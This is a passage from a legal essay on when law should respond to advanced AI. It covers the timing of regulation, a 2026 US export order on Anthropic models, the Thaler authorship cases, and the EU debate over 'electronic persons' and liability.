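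Acting late has its own obstacles, though people who want to wait tend to mention only the ignorance that comes with acting early. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that by the time a technology's effects are clear, groups with an interest in keeping it have grown up around it and resist control. Legal institutions also tend to move more slowly than technology, which scholars call the "pacing problem". *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites research that found many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

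Late action can fail even when everyone agrees on it. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares this to a pandemic. A government that closes its borders early, on thin evidence, may keep a disease out, but if it waits for full evidence, closing them may no longer help. Some writers think AI has already reached that point. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) says there is no practical way to "put the genie back in the bottle", and that strict regulation now would mostly shut down the better uses of AI without eliminating the malicious ones.

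As *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* points out, Collingridge favoured governance that adapts as evidence comes in. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) presents him as a critic of his own dilemma who proposed ways to keep a technology controllable. On this view, it is sensible to make early rules that are easy to revise.

For example, a legislature could require every AI agent that trades with the public to have an identified principal. While few businesses rely on anonymous agents, the rule would cost little, and legislators could repeal it if it proved useless. Once thousands of businesses had built services on such agents, the rule would be expensive and the business owners would lobby against it. Legislators can understand the reason for this rule without knowing how the next generation of models will work, although they would need that knowledge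 to write a technical standard for testing those models.

### Nordmann's "if" and "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann raises a different objection, that early work can mislead people about what is likely. *If and Then* (Nordmann 2007) describes a habit of argument in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement. A writer begins a sentence with something that might happen and ends it with a consequence that demands attention now, which makes the mere possibility look inevitable.

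His plainest example concerns ageing. He accepts that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would face the question of whether withholding the cure was a kind of murder. It does not follow that someone who doubts such research today is complicit in murder, because that conclusion leaves out the "if".

Nordmann also gave an example from law. Some futurologists said that if machine intelligence leads to ever greater machine agency, then "we need to adjust our criminal codes to hold machines responsible". Nordmann thought such claims wasted scarce ethical concern on an incredible future. He contrasted them with the debate on global warming, in which people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow or stop it.

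Nordmann also attacked an inference he found in an essay by Bostrom, who had argued that it is a big assumption that there will be no human-level AI in 2050, and that anyone who makes it should therefore consider the alternative. To Nordmann, this meant taking something seriously merely because nobody could rule it out. Human-level AI by 2050 looks much less remote in 2026 than it did in 2007, but the inference still fails, because people can't prepare for everything they can't rule out.

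The usual answer is that some possibilities would be disruptive enough to deserve attention even if they are remote. Nordmann and Rip reply that this ignores what else people could do with the time. They still want ethicists to think about the future, but to check which predictions are plausible enough to merit "some reflection and action". Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, is friendlier to speculation about computing and argues that it lets people raise questions that might otherwise go unvoiced.

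Some questions about AI are no longer speculative by the test that Nordmann and Rip propose. Machines already act for long periods without supervision, so the question of who should pay for the harm they cause is about the present. What a suffering machine is owed under the law remains a speculative question, because it has not been established that machines can suffer.

The claim about criminal codes shows that the "then" needs checking as well as the "if". Machine agency has grown, much as the futurologists supposed, but legislators could still hold developers and users responsible and leave machines out of the criminal law. Nordmann's objection also allows for rules that state their "if" explicitly, such as trigger clauses, which take effect only when a stated condition is met.

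### The export controls of June 2026

Calo calls the observation that law is always too slow for technology "misguided." He says laws do become outdated, but this is not inevitable and the causes are often political. He worries more that governments lack expertise, which leaves them dependent on what companies tell them or unable to decide at all.

In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly a government can act on advanced AI. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter about its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring the models, including by giving access to any foreign person anywhere, even one of its own employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said the same day that it had taken both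 models offline, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. It had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, DW reported.

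Officials got two of the world's most advanced AI models withdrawn within a day, without needing a new statute. This will encourage anyone who believes that the law can catch up with AI when it has to.

The government's order relied on export controls, which were designed to govern transfers of sensitive technology to foreign countries and people. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of those laws, because it targeted the use of a model, and says it raised legal questions about whether the government can dictate who has access to AI. The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* relays Anthropic's account that officials were worried about reported methods of "jailbreaking" the models, or getting around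 their safeguards against misuse. Restricting access by nationality may keep a model from a foreign intelligence service, but it would not stop an American from jailbreaking it.

The speed came partly from skipping steps. An official told Congress in July that other government agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026). Skipping review may be acceptable in an emergency that lasts 18 days, but it would be a poor way to write a rule that people have to live with for decades.

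Conditions in this episode were also unusually favourable. The government knew which company to write to, that company controlled access to the models, and it complied at once. An orphan AI has no principal to write to, and officials cannot recall copies of a model that strangers run on their own computers.

Withdrawing a model also does not compensate anyone it has injured. A licence requirement does not give a pedestrian with a broken wrist a claim against anyone. If a legislature writes a liability rule after her accident, the rule will usually apply only to later accidents. A court can decide her case under existing law, as American judges did in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* when they settled whether a machine can be an author. However, she must first find someone to sue.

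### Waiting without the long delay

If highly autonomous AI is no longer far off, limited attention is no longer a reason to defer questions about it. Calo asked policymakers to put AI's present harms ahead of speculative ones, and unsupervised agents are now causing harm. His argument still has some force against devoting a lot of attention to the legal status of superintelligent machines.

The worry that rules written now will fit badly is stronger, because it doesn't assume that advanced AI is far off. Nobody knows how businesses will organise teams of agents in five years, and a detailed code for them might age as badly as Nevada's first law. This uncertainty is a reason to write broad rules and revise them, but a weaker reason to leave open the question of who pays for harm, since victims will still need compensation when newer models arrive.

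It is reasonable to trust late action when officials can find a company and order it to stop, but much less so when there is no company to find or the harm has already happened.

Waiting makes sense only if better rules will be in place before serious harm occurs. When experts said advanced AI was centuries away, nobody had to work out how long a legislature would need. Under Patel's estimate of four years, or even Erdil's of fourteen, a lawyer who recommends waiting has to work that out and say who bears the losses in the meantime.

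## Why courts and legal scholars wait for cases

Judges seldom have to make that calculation, because the rules of their office require them to wait regardless of when they expect advanced AI to arrive. Legal scholars have no such rules, so their reasons for waiting are harder to establish.

### What judges may not decide

American federal courts can decide only actual disputes between parties with something at stake. In 1793 the Supreme Court declined to answer a list of legal questions from President Washington's government, and federal judges have refused to give advisory opinions ever since. English courts also generally decline to decide purely hypothetical questions.

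Some courts can answer legal questions before a dispute arises. The Canadian government can refer a question directly to its Supreme Court, which advised in 1998 on whether Quebec could lawfully secede on its own, although Quebec had not tried to. In principle, ministers could ask the same court who should pay for harm caused by an orphan AI. US federal courts and UK courts would normally have to wait for an injured person with a lawyer and someone to sue.

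The need for a defendant also affects which questions reach a judge. The dispute over Air Canada's chatbot reached a tribunal because the passenger knew whose chatbot it was. Someone hurt by a program with no traceable owner may have nobody to name in a claim, so the cases where the law is least clear are also among the least likely to produce a ruling. Bennett Moses (2007) observes more generally in *Recurring Dilemmas* that not every technology generates litigation.

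Judges try to decide no more than the dispute before them requires. If a statute covers the subject, they usually leave any change to the legislature. They have more freedom to change law that judges made. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a 1932 case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, the House of Lords recognised that manufacturers owe a duty of care to consumers they never meet. The Law Commission notes that European product liability legislation came some 50 years later. A British court could extend the law of negligence to a new kind of AI accident in the same way, without waiting for Parliament.

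### A picture with no human author

In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on whether a machine can be an author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to the US Copyright Office in 2019 to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He listed himself as the owner and the Creativity Machine, an AI system he had built, as the author. He wrote that the work was "Created autonomously by machine". The Office refused because no human had created the picture, and it refused twice more when he asked it to reconsider.

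Thaler agreed with the Office about the facts but argued that the law should not require a human author. When he went to court, he argued for the first time that he had directed the machine and so might be the author himself. The trial judge held that he had raised this too late, and the appeal judges would not consider it.

Thaler in effect created his own live dispute by filing an application that was refused. Anyone who wants a ruling on machine authorship can do the same, but no one can apply for a ruling on who pays when an orphan AI hurts someone.

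In March 2025, three appeal judges ruled against Thaler in an opinion written by Judge Patricia Millett. The Copyright Act of 1976 does not define "author", so the judges looked at what its other provisions imply about authors. An author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists, and so must be able to own property. Protection generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to a widow, widower or children when the author dies. An owner who transfers a copyright has to sign a document. Joint authors must intend to combine their contributions. The Act mentions machines only as tools.

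The judges reasoned that these provisions, read together, make sense only if authors are human. They did not treat any one provision as a test. Plenty of authors have no children, and in the nineteenth century married women wrote copyrighted books although the law barred them from owning the copyrights.

Thaler's best counterexample was the corporation, which under the Act can hold the copyright in what its employees produce. The judges replied that such an employer is only "considered the author", which they took to mean that a human creates the work and the law then transfers the authorship. This reading relies heavily on the word "considered", but the rest of the Act supports it.

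### The computer as an "inert instrument"

The judges also relied on history. The Copyright Office had formally required a human author since 1973, and the judges inferred that Congress adopted this understanding when it used the word "author" in 1976. They found support in the 1978 final report of CONTU, a commission Congress had created in 1974 to study copyright and new technology. The commission compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter. It called the computer an "inert instrument" which, once a human had activated it, was "capable of doing only what it is directed to do".

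The D.C. Circuit used the report as evidence of what Congress meant in the 1970s, which is an ordinary way to read a statute. The judges did not present it as a description of AI in 2025, and their reading of the Act's other provisions might well have been enough without it. But under this method, the same rule applies whether or not the report describes current AI accurately. An agent that spends a day choosing its own steps through a software project has little in common with a typewriter, yet the Act treats them the same way until Congress changes it.

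Congress can also strengthen the old rule by doing nothing. The judges suggested that Congress's failure to amend the Act since 1976 might count as acceptance of how courts had read it. So when a court leaves a question to the legislature, the existing rule still applies, and it can become harder to change the longer the legislature waits.

The judges also write about machines in general: "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything." They cite nothing for this claim. It is probably true of the Creativity Machine, but they did not need to decide whether it will be true of every later system.

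### Data and "time enough"

Thaler argued that the human-authorship rule would discourage people from making new work with AI. The judges answered that people who use AI can still claim copyright in their own work, and that machines do not respond to economic incentives. They conceded that someone might one day build a creative machine that did, and gave the example of Data, the android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, whose intelligence they thought comparable to a human's. They wrote that Congress and the Copyright Office would have "time enough" to deal with such machines once they existed.

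In Thaler v. Perlmutter, the judges held that no machine can be an author under the current Copyright Act, which would also rule out Star Trek's Data, but they left others to decide whether the law should change. The fourth premise of the usual argument for waiting is that there will be enough time. The judges gave no reason to think so, though they noted that the Copyright Office and Congress were already studying AI, and that in January 2025 the Office had recommended leaving the law on AI-generated works as it was.

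In copyright, a mistake about timing does fairly little harm. If nobody owns a picture, anyone can copy it, and some people may lose income they had hoped for. A court that waited for the legislature to address physical injuries would leave victims without compensation in the meantime.

Courts can also preserve the legislature's options by ruling narrowly. The Copyright Office had argued that the Constitution requires human authors. The judges declined to rule on the point, quoting a maxim that when a court need not decide more, "it is necessary not to decide more". If they had accepted the argument, Congress could not have recognised machine authors by ordinary statute.

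They also left open how much a human must contribute when a person and an AI system make something together, which is the question most people who use AI tools face. In 2023, for example, the Copyright Office refused to register the AI-generated images in a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, even though the applicant had listed a human author. Thaler got a clear answer because he disclaimed any human contribution, but few other applicants have the question he raised.

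### The American and British supreme courts

In October 2025, Thaler petitioned the US Supreme Court to hear the case. According to Baker Botts' *Supreme Court Denies Petition on Copyright Authorship by AI* (2026), he also raised the wider issue of whether anyone can copyright what an AI system produces "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution" from a human.

The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Supreme Court, urged the justices not to hear Thaler's case. IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026) reports that people on both sides of the debate over AI authorship wanted the justices to clarify the law. Two conservative groups told the justices in a joint brief that "continued silence by the Court on this issue is no longer helpful".

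Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* that the Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, without comment. Declining a case does not decide who was right, so other appeals courts may still disagree with the D.C. Circuit.

The UK Supreme Court did hear Thaler, in a patent case it decided in December 2023, *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks*. He had applied for patents on a food container and a flashing light, and named DABUS, another of his AI systems, as the inventor. The justices held unanimously that an inventor must be a human being under the Patents Act 1977, and that owning DABUS did not entitle Thaler to patents on what it produced.

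They too separated what the statute meant from what the policy should be. Lord Kitchin, who wrote the judgment, said the appeal was not about whether the law should allow patents on inventions that machines make autonomously. He also observed that Thaler had never claimed to be the inventor himself, using DABUS as a sophisticated tool, and that the result might well have been different if he had. In both countries, the courts applied a statute from the 1970s and ruled firmly against Thaler. British inventors at least have their highest court's reasoning to work from, but in both countries Thaler's choice of argument meant the judges did not address the more common situation in which a person works with an AI system.

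Parliament had already shown that a legislature need not wait for litigation. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work with no human author was the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation. Parliament wrote that rule decades before image generators became common, and it credited a human instead of deciding what a machine is. However, it can be unclear whether the person who made the arrangements is the developer or the user.

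### What might hold scholars back

A law professor can answer a hypothetical question at any time, and some have been answering questions about AI since 1992. Others may hold back for reasons including their method, audience, career prospects, embarrassment about science fiction and lack of technical training. The evidence for each of these explanations is weak, and there is some evidence against them.

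Lawyers in common-law countries learn to work from decided cases, so a subject without cases may seem to offer nothing to analyse. Fish and Haskell (2022), in *Law and Technology in the US Law School Industry*, say that one common kind of article resembles a legal brief to a hypothetical court. They also say that writers on law and technology almost always pick an innovation, set out its benefits and drawbacks, and look for a balance they are comfortable with.

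Fish and Haskell catalogued courses, staff, research centres and journals at 197 accredited American law schools, mostly from the schools' websites. Their catalogue can't show how articles argue, so their account of the formula is an informed impression. Even if it is correct, a scholar writing for a hypothetical court is already writing about a case that has not happened. Comparing common-law scholars with those in countries where legal training starts from a code could test the explanation. If working from cases is the cause, the second group should defer less often. No one appears to have made this comparison.

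Scholars may also choose subjects where judges and regulators can use their work soon. Wu's *Book Review*, which assesses Calo's book on how to study law and technology, describes legal scholars as having "outcome-oriented goals". A professor who wants to influence a pending bill, for example, has a reason to write about that bill.

The best evidence about that audience comes from *Existential Advocacy* (Bliss 2024), a study of lawyers and other legal advocates who work on existential risks, meaning events that would end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Bliss interviewed 53 people and spent time inside one of their organisations, the Legal Priorities Project. One interviewee said lawmakers often ask how they can think about such risks with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat".

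That is a second-hand report about lawmakers, from someone who wanted more of their attention. It would explain professors' choices only if professors pick subjects to suit lawmakers, which is plausible but unproven. The study is stronger evidence that lawyers can organise their work without waiting for cases. Bliss found that these advocates choose their goals through formal procedures meant to maximise impact and limit cognitive bias. They see themselves as representing future generations, who cannot hire a lawyer or bring a claim, so they cannot realistically wait for instructions.

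Career incentives may encourage deferral if hiring committees and journal editors prefer work on current law, but this is conjecture. No study seems to have compared how articles on present and future AI fare. Fish and Haskell, however, think people often make claims about digital technology transforming universities to advance their careers or justify a reorganisation, because technology is a "useful buzzword". An ambitious scholar might therefore gain by writing about the most futuristic systems.

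Lawyers' limited technical training is another possible explanation, but it is also conjecture. A law professor who cannot evaluate a forecast about AI may not want to build an article on it. But Reid and colleagues had the technical knowledge and still left the question of an agent without a principal to lawyers, because they considered it a legal question. Better technical training for lawyers would help only if it made them more willing to answer.

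### Science fiction in legal writing

The idea that lawyers avoid anything resembling science fiction has the most evidence against it. Tranter argues in *Nomology, Ontology, and Phenomenology of Law and Technology* (2007) that speculation is a basic part of legal writing on technology. Writers ask what would happen if a technology developed in a certain way, then give evidence that their speculation is reasonable. Tranter calls this law's "speculative jurisdiction" and regards science fiction as one of its main resources.

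One of Tranter's examples is a 2003 article on nanotechnology by the law professor Glenn Reynolds. Without waiting for a case, Reynolds considered a ban and a restriction to military uses, rejected both, and recommended a mixture of guidelines and licensing. Tranter thinks the article follows the story of Frankenstein, with a reckless science, a creature that may turn out good or evil, and a vulnerable society, except that the law is used to control the creature. Tranter also complains that Reynolds leaves the final step to political will without asking how it works.

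Tranter has found the same habit in other subjects. The abstract of a 2011 article, reprinted in *Science Fiction as Spur to Law* (2012), describes how images from science fiction support legal writing on early space technology, in vitro fertilisation and virtual worlds. Tranter's chapter *From Law and Technology to Law as Technology* (2021) adds the response to Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. After scientists announced Dolly's birth in 1997, lawmakers in many Western countries acted to prevent futures they disliked, including human cloning, which nobody had done. In *The legal imaginary and science fiction* (2024), Green, Travis and Tranter likewise treat speculation as inherent in the field.

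These works come from one line of research, so they do not independently confirm one another. They also concern people who chose to write about technology, and colleagues who find the subject embarrassing may never have published anything for Tranter to study. The D.C. Circuit's use of Data suggests a narrower version of the explanation, in which lawyers are happy to discuss science fiction but take a question's resemblance to it as a sign that the question can wait. This is limited evidence, since it comes from one playful passage in one opinion.

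### Invented cases

Lawyers can reason about events that never happened. Students sit examinations on made-up accidents, and judges test arguments by changing the facts. Even in *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the House of Lords decided only whether the manufacturer would owe a duty if the claimant's story was true. The parties settled before any court determined whether there had been a snail in her ginger beer.

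The Law Commission's 2025 discussion paper also relies on invented cases. Besides the household robot that injures an infant and the system that misleads investors, it describes two competitors whose AI agents fix prices without either company knowing, and a hospital system with a long chain of suppliers. In all of these, a person or company made or deployed the system, and the Commission asks how existing rules apply to them.

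This may help explain which questions lawyers put off. An invented case usually changes a fact or two and leaves the rest of the law in place. But if the case has no principal, there may be nobody for the rules on carelessness, knowledge or employment to apply to. Precedent then helps much less, and the writer has to propose something new. Some lawyers, such as Solum and Bayern, are willing to do that. This explanation is an inference from a handful of examples.

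### How the Law Commission raised legal personality

The Commission discussed legal personality at the end of its paper, after noting that many of the problems it had described arise partly because AI systems are not legal persons. It called personality a "potentially radical option" and acknowledged that the idea "may seem futuristic".

The Commission's reasons for granting AI systems legal personality were that it could fill gaps in liability, encourage innovation by separating developers from their systems' debts, and give the systems a reason to avoid liability. The third reason conflicts with the D.C. Circuit's view, stated four months earlier, that machines do not respond to economic incentives. If the court was right, AI systems would have to change a good deal before the threat of a lawsuit could influence them. The Commission's reasons against personality were that developers might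 use AI systems as "liability shields" and that it would be complicated to give a system money and assets from which a victim could collect.

The Commission then asked which systems would qualify for legal personality. It thought personality seemed inappropriate for a spam filter but was less sure about AI agents. It listed autonomy, awareness and intentionality as features that theorists have proposed as a threshold. A legislature would also have to decide whether an AI person needed human owners, as a company has shareholders, and whether those owners should have limited liability. Courts would need a standard of care for a system that is better than a professional at some parts of a job and worse at others, and a way to punish the system for a crime.

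The Commission answered none of these questions, and its paper deliberately contains no proposals for reform, which is deferral by the definition used here. It wrote that it was not clear whether any current system was advanced enough to warrant legal personality. But the Commission responded to uncertainty differently from the D.C. Circuit. It thought lawyers should consider whether to discuss personality further now, because highly advanced AI might arrive in the near future.

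The Commission has gone beyond discussion when its task was to recommend a law. It reviewed the rules for self-driving vehicles with its Scottish counterpart at the government's request and reported in 2022. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act two years later, before any driverless taxi service operated in Britain. For AI more generally, the 2025 paper mentions only that a future project may address civil or criminal liability, and that a pending review of product liability will partly concern AI.

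## The European proposal for electronic persons

The European Parliament suggested legal personality for robots eight years before the Law Commission called it a "potentially radical option" for AI. The Parliament can't ordinarily propose EU laws. As EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) explains, it has to ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, which may refuse but must give its reasons.

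### The request of February 2017

Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the Parliament's Socialist group, wrote the proposal for the legal affairs committee. Her first draft, the *Projet de rapport contenant des recommandations à la Commission* (Delvaux, 2016), is dated 31 May 2016. The committee approved a version in January 2017 by 17 votes to two, with two abstentions. According to MacSurfer's *Robot kill switches & legal status*, the draft would have given the most sophisticated robots a status "with specific rights and obligations". The paragraph that the full Parliament adopted on 16 February 2017 omits the reference to rights.

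In paragraph 59 of its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the European Parliament asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" the implications of all possible legal solutions, and listed six. The first five concern insurance, compensation funds and a public register. The last, 59(f), is "a specific legal status for robots in the long run", under which "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" might become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament added that this status might apply wherever robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties.

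The European Parliament was much firmer about insurance and compensation than about electronic persons. In an annex on what the new law should contain, it recommended compulsory insurance for autonomous robots and a fund to pay for harm that no insurance covers. The annex does not mention electronic persons. In paragraph 56, members wrote that "at least at the present stage" responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. They asked for a law on questions foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years, or until about 2032.

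Paragraph 59(f) therefore deferred the question by passing it to another body and leaving the answer for the long term. Some members wanted to defer more than this question. In the debate the day before the vote, Michał Boni, who spoke for the civil liberties committee, said it was "not the time for strong regulation" and preferred codes of conduct and existing laws (European Parliament, 2017).

Published figures for the vote differ. A press release that the European Parliament (2017) issued the same afternoon gives 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* (2017), published by the Brussels news agency that day, gives the same numbers. The Parliament's online procedure file, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. *Delvaux report adopted*, from the bioethics news site Genethique, gives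 313 to 285 and wrongly reports that members voted to create a "legal identity" for robots. The first set of figures is the best supported, because the Parliament's press office and an outside reporter both gave it on the day of the vote.

### The open letter and Delvaux's reply

In April 2018 critics wrote an open letter to the Commission and its president, Jean-Claude Juncker. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* describes them as AI and robotics researchers, industry leaders, health specialists, political leaders, and experts in law and ethics. Agence Europe reported that the letter had 162 signatories by 13 April.

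The signatories thought that Parliament had overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do and had only a superficial understanding of how robots learn and how unpredictable they are. They also blamed "a robot perception distorted by science fiction" and by sensational press announcements. The complaint about science fiction is easy to understand, because the resolution opens with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion and the Golem of Prague, and a footnote sets out Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. But Parliament cited Asimov's laws to say that they must bind designers, producers and operators, because nobody can convert them into machine code.

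A year earlier, the roboticist Alan Winfield had made a similar but gentler objection. In Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017), he called personhood "the solution to a problem that doesn't exist" but understood why a report on liability would raise it for discussion. He regretted that most press coverage had led with personhood, because he saw much else to like in the report, including a proposed European agency for robotics.

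Delvaux answered the letter on 13 April, saying that the Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to analyse the consequences and the legal issues. She had defended the report in much the same way before. In slides from July 2017, the French law lecturer Nathalie Nevejans quotes her as saying that the report does not state anywhere that robots must have legal personality. Nevejans replied that many parts of the resolution seem to encourage it, including paragraph 59 and recital AC, where members ask whether robots' autonomy calls for a new legal category.

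Delvaux was right about what members had voted for. Nevejans has a point about the direction they were taking, since people rarely ask for a study of an idea they consider absurd. But electronic personhood was one of six options, and the only one members deferred to the long run.

### The Expert Group, and the Parliament's change of mind

In May 2018 the Commission asked outside experts, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, how liability law should adapt to new technology. Their report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), contains 34 findings, most of them about the duties of people and companies. The eighth is that liability law can work without making autonomous systems legal persons.

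The experts found only that there is "currently" no need for the status, and they took no position on questions of company law, such as whether an AI could sit on a board. They spoke for themselves and not for the Commission.

The Parliament later took the same view. In a resolution on civil liability for AI, adopted on 20 October 2020, it wrote that AI systems do not need legal personality, reasoning that any harm is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with the system. It had dropped its own suggestion, which was meant for the "long run", in less than four years.

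### Whether some harm has no human behind it

The case for electronic persons is that autonomous robots will sometimes cause harm for which no human is responsible, that somebody ought to compensate the victim, and that a robot with its own money could do so.

The European Parliament began its argument in the recitals, the lettered reasons at the start of a resolution. In recital AB, members reasoned that the more autonomous robots are, the less they are simple tools in the hands of a manufacturer, owner or user. In recital AF, they concluded that once a robot can take autonomous decisions, the traditional rules "would not make it possible to identify the party responsible for providing compensation". Parliament's minutes of the sitting, *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), list a separate roll-call vote on each of these recitals, which suggests that some members disputed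 them.

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies disagreed. It held that harm from even fully autonomous technology is "generally reducible" to risks attributable to existing persons, human or corporate. Where it is not, the group thought new laws directed at individuals would work better than a new kind of legal person.

The two bodies were answering slightly different questions. Members of the Parliament were describing existing rules, which may well leave nobody liable in negligence when a delivery robot swerves unforeseeably. The experts were considering rules that a legislature could write, such as strict liability for whoever runs the robot, which would close this gap without making the robot a person.

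This reply is just as strong when robots are more independent. A grocery company that sends a robot to make deliveries has chosen to create the risk and earns money from it, even if no one there can predict the robot's route. The Parliament had included a version of this argument in paragraph 56, under which a trainer's responsibility increases with the robot's autonomy. Members did not explain how that fits with recital AF.

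The reply holds only if a court can attribute the risk to a person. Nobody runs or profits from an orphan AI, and its maker may be unknown or bankrupt. The experts wrote "generally" and the Parliament wrote "nearly always" in 2020, so both allowed for such cases. The new laws directed at individuals would presumably have to apply to a former owner or developer, which requires that somebody can identify one.

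### Whether somebody must pay

The second step departs from the starting point of liability law. The experts point out that a loss normally stays with the person who suffers it unless there is a convincing reason to move it to someone else.

The experts offer a test, called functional equivalence, for when there is such a reason. For example, a hospital's surgical robot malfunctions unforeseeably and injures a patient, even though the staff took every possible care. If a doctor on the hospital's staff had done something comparable, the hospital would have had to pay under the national rules on employers' liability. The experts argue that it would be inconsistent for the patient to get nothing because the hospital used a machine.

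On this test, the second step is true of a great many accidents but not all. If a human could have caused the same harm without anyone owing compensation, the victim of a robot has no better claim. The test covers more accidents as businesses hand more human work to machines, so growing autonomy strengthens the second step, though that step still doesn't identify who should pay.

### Whether the robot could pay

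The most damaging objections were to the idea of a robot with its own money. The experts accept that a legal person needn't have all the rights of a human, or even of a company, and that in theory it could have only obligations. But a legal person with no property is useless to a victim, because civil liability is ultimately a claim on somebody's assets.

The experts give the example of a fully autonomous car that is liable for its own accidents, in place of its operator. Someone would have to pay the insurance premiums or give the car assets, and the experts ask who. If the money is too little, victims will seek compensation from whoever benefits from the car, and courts will be under pressure to let them. The experts call this "piercing the electronic veil", after "piercing the corporate veil", where a court holds a company's owners liable for its debts. If the money is enough to match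 what victims get under existing rules, then making the car a person is "a mere formality".

Suppose a manufacturer puts €50,000 into a fund for each delivery robot, and one of the robots causes €400,000 in injuries. If only the robot is liable, the victim recovers an eighth of the loss, and the manufacturer has sold the robot at a price that doesn't reflect most of the harm. If the manufacturer has to pay the rest, it is still liable.

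The first outcome worried Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. In their 2017 article, *Of, for, and by the people*, they argued that people would use electronic persons to shield themselves from liability, and that victims would be left with a claim against something that could not be held to account. A company that expects its robots to cause expensive accidents has an incentive to make the robots liable for the damages instead of itself.

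This was a plausible reading of the resolution. In paragraph 59(c), a separate option from electronic personhood, the European Parliament suggested that manufacturers, programmers, owners and users might "benefit from limited liability" if they paid into a compensation fund or jointly took out insurance. Under paragraph 52, however, the future law should not restrict the damages a victim can recover, except for damage to property, merely because a machine caused the harm. The pedestrian with the broken wrist could therefore claim in full, while the owner of a smashed shop window might face a cap. But the pedestrian could collect only what the fund was able to pay, and members did not say who would cover a shortfall.

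In the best reply, *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the Italian legal scholars Bertolini and Episcopo agree that the experts' conclusion is probably right for many applications, but object to excluding personality for every kind of machine. They think personality could be useful for some kinds, as it is for companies. The law would require the system to register, disclose information to the public, hold a minimum amount of capital and perhaps carry insurance. Those who create and operate it could hold shares, receive part of its earnings and bear its liabilities in proportion. The earnings would add to the money available for victims.

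A registered electronic person would give victims a single defendant. Without one, the victim of a driverless car crash might have to choose between suing the producer, the owner, the driver and a company that provides remote services to the car. Working out each one's share is expensive enough to put people off small claims, or to make them sue the owner as the easiest target. If the victim could sue the electronic person instead, the people behind it would divide the bill among themselves.

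That is a real answer to the charge of "mere formality", since a status that adds no money can still spare a victim a good deal of litigation. Bertolini and Episcopo are less fair when they conclude that the experts excluded personality on strictly "ontological" grounds, that is, because of what machines are. The experts' main reasons are practical and concern assets, caps and evasion, and they write that personality would make sense only if it helped the law to deal with new technology. The complaint about breadth is stronger, because the finding covers all autonomous systems but the experts give only one example, a car.

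Whether the Italian scheme avoids the shielding problem depends on what proportional liability means. If shareholders can lose only what they invested, the victim of a large accident will not be fully compensated. If they owe the whole remainder, the victim may have to pursue several people again. Minimum capital and insurance would reduce the shortfall if regulators can estimate how much harm a system might do. Bertolini and Episcopo warn that insurance may fail where risks are very high or hard to calculate, and the risks of a highly autonomous system may be both.

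They also conclude by favoring, overall, strict liability for one clearly identified party who benefits from the technology and controls its risks. Such a rule also gives the victim a single defendant, without creating a new kind of person. Legal personality is then useful mainly for systems with so many contributors that none is the obvious one to hold liable.

An insurer or a public body can hold the money in a compensation fund, so a robot does not need to own it. Europe already has a similar arrangement for cars, in which a guarantee fund pays people injured by uninsured drivers. The Parliament's annex recommended much the same for robots.

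### Whether a robot is like a company

Supporters of electronic persons usually answer doubts about the idea by pointing out that companies are already legal persons. The open letter rejected the comparison on the ground that human beings represent and direct a company.

The law relies on the people behind a company in several ways. Investors supply the money that creditors can claim. Directors decide what the company does, and a court can question them, disqualify them or, if they commit crimes, send them to prison. Because investors and directors have something to lose, the threat of a lawsuit can change how the company behaves. An electronic person with nobody behind it would have only the money it had been given, and no one would have a reason to take more care after a lawsuit.

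The objection does not apply to Bertolini and Episcopo's version, which has shareholders, but a legislature could make those shareholders liable directly. Electronic personhood avoids the objection only for systems with known and solvent backers, and victims of those systems need it least. The comparison with companies fails for systems that have lost their backers, which are the cases where supporters would want to rely on it.

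If American law does allow a program to control a company with no members, as Shawn Bayern argues, then not every company has people behind it. But that makes such companies look more dangerous without making robots look like suitable defendants.

### What has changed since 2017

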